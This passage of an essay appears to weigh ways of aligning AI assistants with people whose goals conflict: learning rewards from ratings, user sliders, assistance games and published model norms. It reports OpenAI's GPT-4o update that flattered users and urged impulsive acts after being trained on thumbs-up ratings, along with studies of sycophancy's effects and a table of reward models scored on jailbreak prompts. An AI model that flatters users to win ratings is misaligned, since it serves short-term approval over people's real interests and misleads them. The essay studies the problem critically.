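When the list of errors is included, the critique beats it every time. Praise beats the critique 60% of the time, but the critique has the higher average win rate. The learned reward therefore favours the critique or the praise depending on which other answers the developer included, even though nothing about the woman has changed. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons alone, however many there are.

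In April 2025, OpenAI discovered how misleading ratings can be when it released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several rewards, and their relative weights shape how a model behaves. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

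Before OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, most of its tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the update, then had to withdraw it a few days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

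It promised to test new models for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings were good. It also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training and to let users choose between several default personalities.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested the effects of flattery on 800 people, who each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some participants got a version that took their side. Compared with the other participants, they rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

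Someone who has quarrelled with a friend may want both to feel justified and to have the friend back. The ratings reward a chatbot for serving only the first goal. But Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions straight after the chat, so their results don't show whether anyone later wished they had apologised.

Real conversations provide some evidence of regret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could lead people to believe false things, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate collection of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people sent messages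 that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

These are a few cases, and the people who felt regret may not be the ones who gave good ratings. Sharma and colleagues also mention that many people may have a robust desire to let somebody else decide. If so, a high rating might reflect a lasting goal.

### Letting the person set the balance

If one signal can't represent several goals, a system could learn a separate reward for each and let the person decide how much each counts. A feed might predict both how much a user will enjoy a post now and how glad she will be tomorrow that she saw it, then give her a slider to set the balance between the two.

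A system may be able to detect a conflict between goals even if nobody has labelled the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues used comparisons in which raters had judged half the pairs of answers for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They then tested reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful answer to an ordinary prompt |
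|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52% | 73% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 4% | 50% |
| Trained on both, one value per answer | 25% | 68% |
| Trained on both, judging by the low end of a range of values | 13% | 66% |

The model in the last row estimates a range of values for each answer instead of a single number. An answer that is very helpful but also harmful gets a wide range, so judging answers by the low end penalises it. The model produced these ranges without data on which goal each rater was applying. However, the ranges don't determine how to resolve the conflict, and someone willing to take more risks would want a different rule.

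The main problem with letting people set the balance themselves is that they may be conflicted about that too. Bob might move a slider towards health on Sunday night and move it back on Monday. A designer could delay every change by a day so that a craving couldn't alter the setting at once, but this favours what Bob wanted the day before. Many people may also never touch the slider, in which case the developer has set the balance for them. According to Milli and colleagues, real platforms rarely observe stated preferences, whether from surveys or from buttons such as "Do not recommend".

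### Staying uncertain and asking

Stuart Russell and several colleagues have proposed that an assistant should try to maximise a person's reward while remaining uncertain about what that reward is, an arrangement they call an *assistance game*. The person's actions and answers are evidence about the reward, so the assistant has a reason to ask before doing anything she might object to, and to let her switch it off.

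Suppose an assistant does Bob's weekly shopping and thinks there is a 60% chance that he wants cigarettes and a 40% chance that he is trying to quit. Buying them would be worth 2 to him in the first case and −4 in the second. If the assistant buys them without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4. If it doesn't buy them, the value is 0. If it asks him and follows his answer, the expected value is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, or 1.0 after subtracting 0.2 for the bother of answering, so it should ask.

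This assumes that Bob's answer reveals his reward. If the assistant asks during a craving and Bob says yes whether or not he is trying to quit, asking has an expected value of −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6, which is worse than buying nothing without asking.

A more basic problem is that the assistant treats Bob's conflict as a gap in its own knowledge. It assumes that he has one reward, so when his answers change, it concludes that some are errors. If he says yes to cigarettes in the pub and no at home, and the assistant asks him in the pub three times out of four, it will conclude that he wants them. A different assistant could allow for Bob having two rewards, but it would need to know which one to maximise, and asking him would raise the same problem.

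Asking still works well when a person knows what she wants and the assistant doesn't, as with most shopping. It also works when she would welcome a chance to think. The question may then help her form a preference, so the assistant has to be careful how it asks.

### Following norms for the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow standards for what a good assistant does, instead of trying to satisfy its user's preferences. They think it is unclear what it would mean to align an assistant with a person's preferences, because those preferences change over time and differ between contexts.

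People already treat Bob somewhat like this. A shopkeeper sells him cigarettes without comment, his doctor brings up quitting, and a friend he has asked for help may hide the packet. Their role and what he has asked of them determine which of his goals they serve, so none of them has to work out which goal is really his.

By early 2026, two large developers had published norms that partly follow this approach. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's public document on how its models should behave. The models are meant to avoid sycophancy unless a user or developer asks for something else. The company also commits to optimising answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

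Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells Claude to consider what users ask for, the deeper goals behind their requests, their right to run their own lives, and their long-term wellbeing. It accepts users' reliance on Claude if they "would endorse [it] on reflection". Claude should ask for clarification when a request is truly ambiguous, and shouldn't assume too much about what a user "really" wants. If Bob asked where to buy cheap cigarettes, these norms would seem to allow Claude to mention his plan to quit, but not to withhold the answer.

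So a model that follows the norms still needs a criterion. Anthropic uses reflective endorsement, and all the objections to the authority of the reflective self apply to it. But the norms limit how often the model has to apply the criterion, since most of Bob's requests have nothing to do with smoking.

The main drawback of this approach is that it gives power to whoever writes the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that everyone with a stake in the norms should negotiate and agree on them. At present, companies write their own norms. OpenAI collects feedback from the public, but its staff approve the final text.

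Models also don't always follow the norms. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released its flattering update, and *SpecEval* (2025) cites this as an example of the gaps between what developers promise and what models do. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations, each checking one requirement in the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them and GPT-5.4 Thinking, a newer model, in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest, at 89%, and it also graded the answers. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test doesn't weight requirements by importance. The test also uses simple everyday requests, so it doesn't test how a model would treat someone like Bob over several months.

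### Evidence that could favour one proposal

Researchers could compare the three proposals by recruiting people with a known conflict, such as smokers who say they want to quit, and randomly assigning each person one of the three kinds of assistant. Choosing what to measure is difficult. Counting cigarettes would mean deciding in advance that quitting is the right goal, and counting how often people use the assistant would repeat the mistake of the feeds. Researchers would do better to record what people choose, enjoy and endorse, and see whether one assistant does best on all three.

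Even if no proposal won on every measure, some results would favour particular ones. Sliders would look better if people used them and chose similar settings in different moods. Asking would look better if Bob gave the same answer before a cigarette as after one, and seldom regretted it later. Norms would look better if his answers kept changing but he and other smokers largely agreed about what an assistant in a given role ought to do.

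Developers could start with a simpler study: show people some of the answers they gave a thumbs-up a month ago, explain what happened next if anything did, and ask them to rate the answers again. If the two ratings nearly always matched, short-term feedback would be a reasonable guide to what people want from a chatbot. If the ratings often differed for conversations about a quarrel or a habit, but rarely for those about code, developers would know where to stop relying on short-term feedback.
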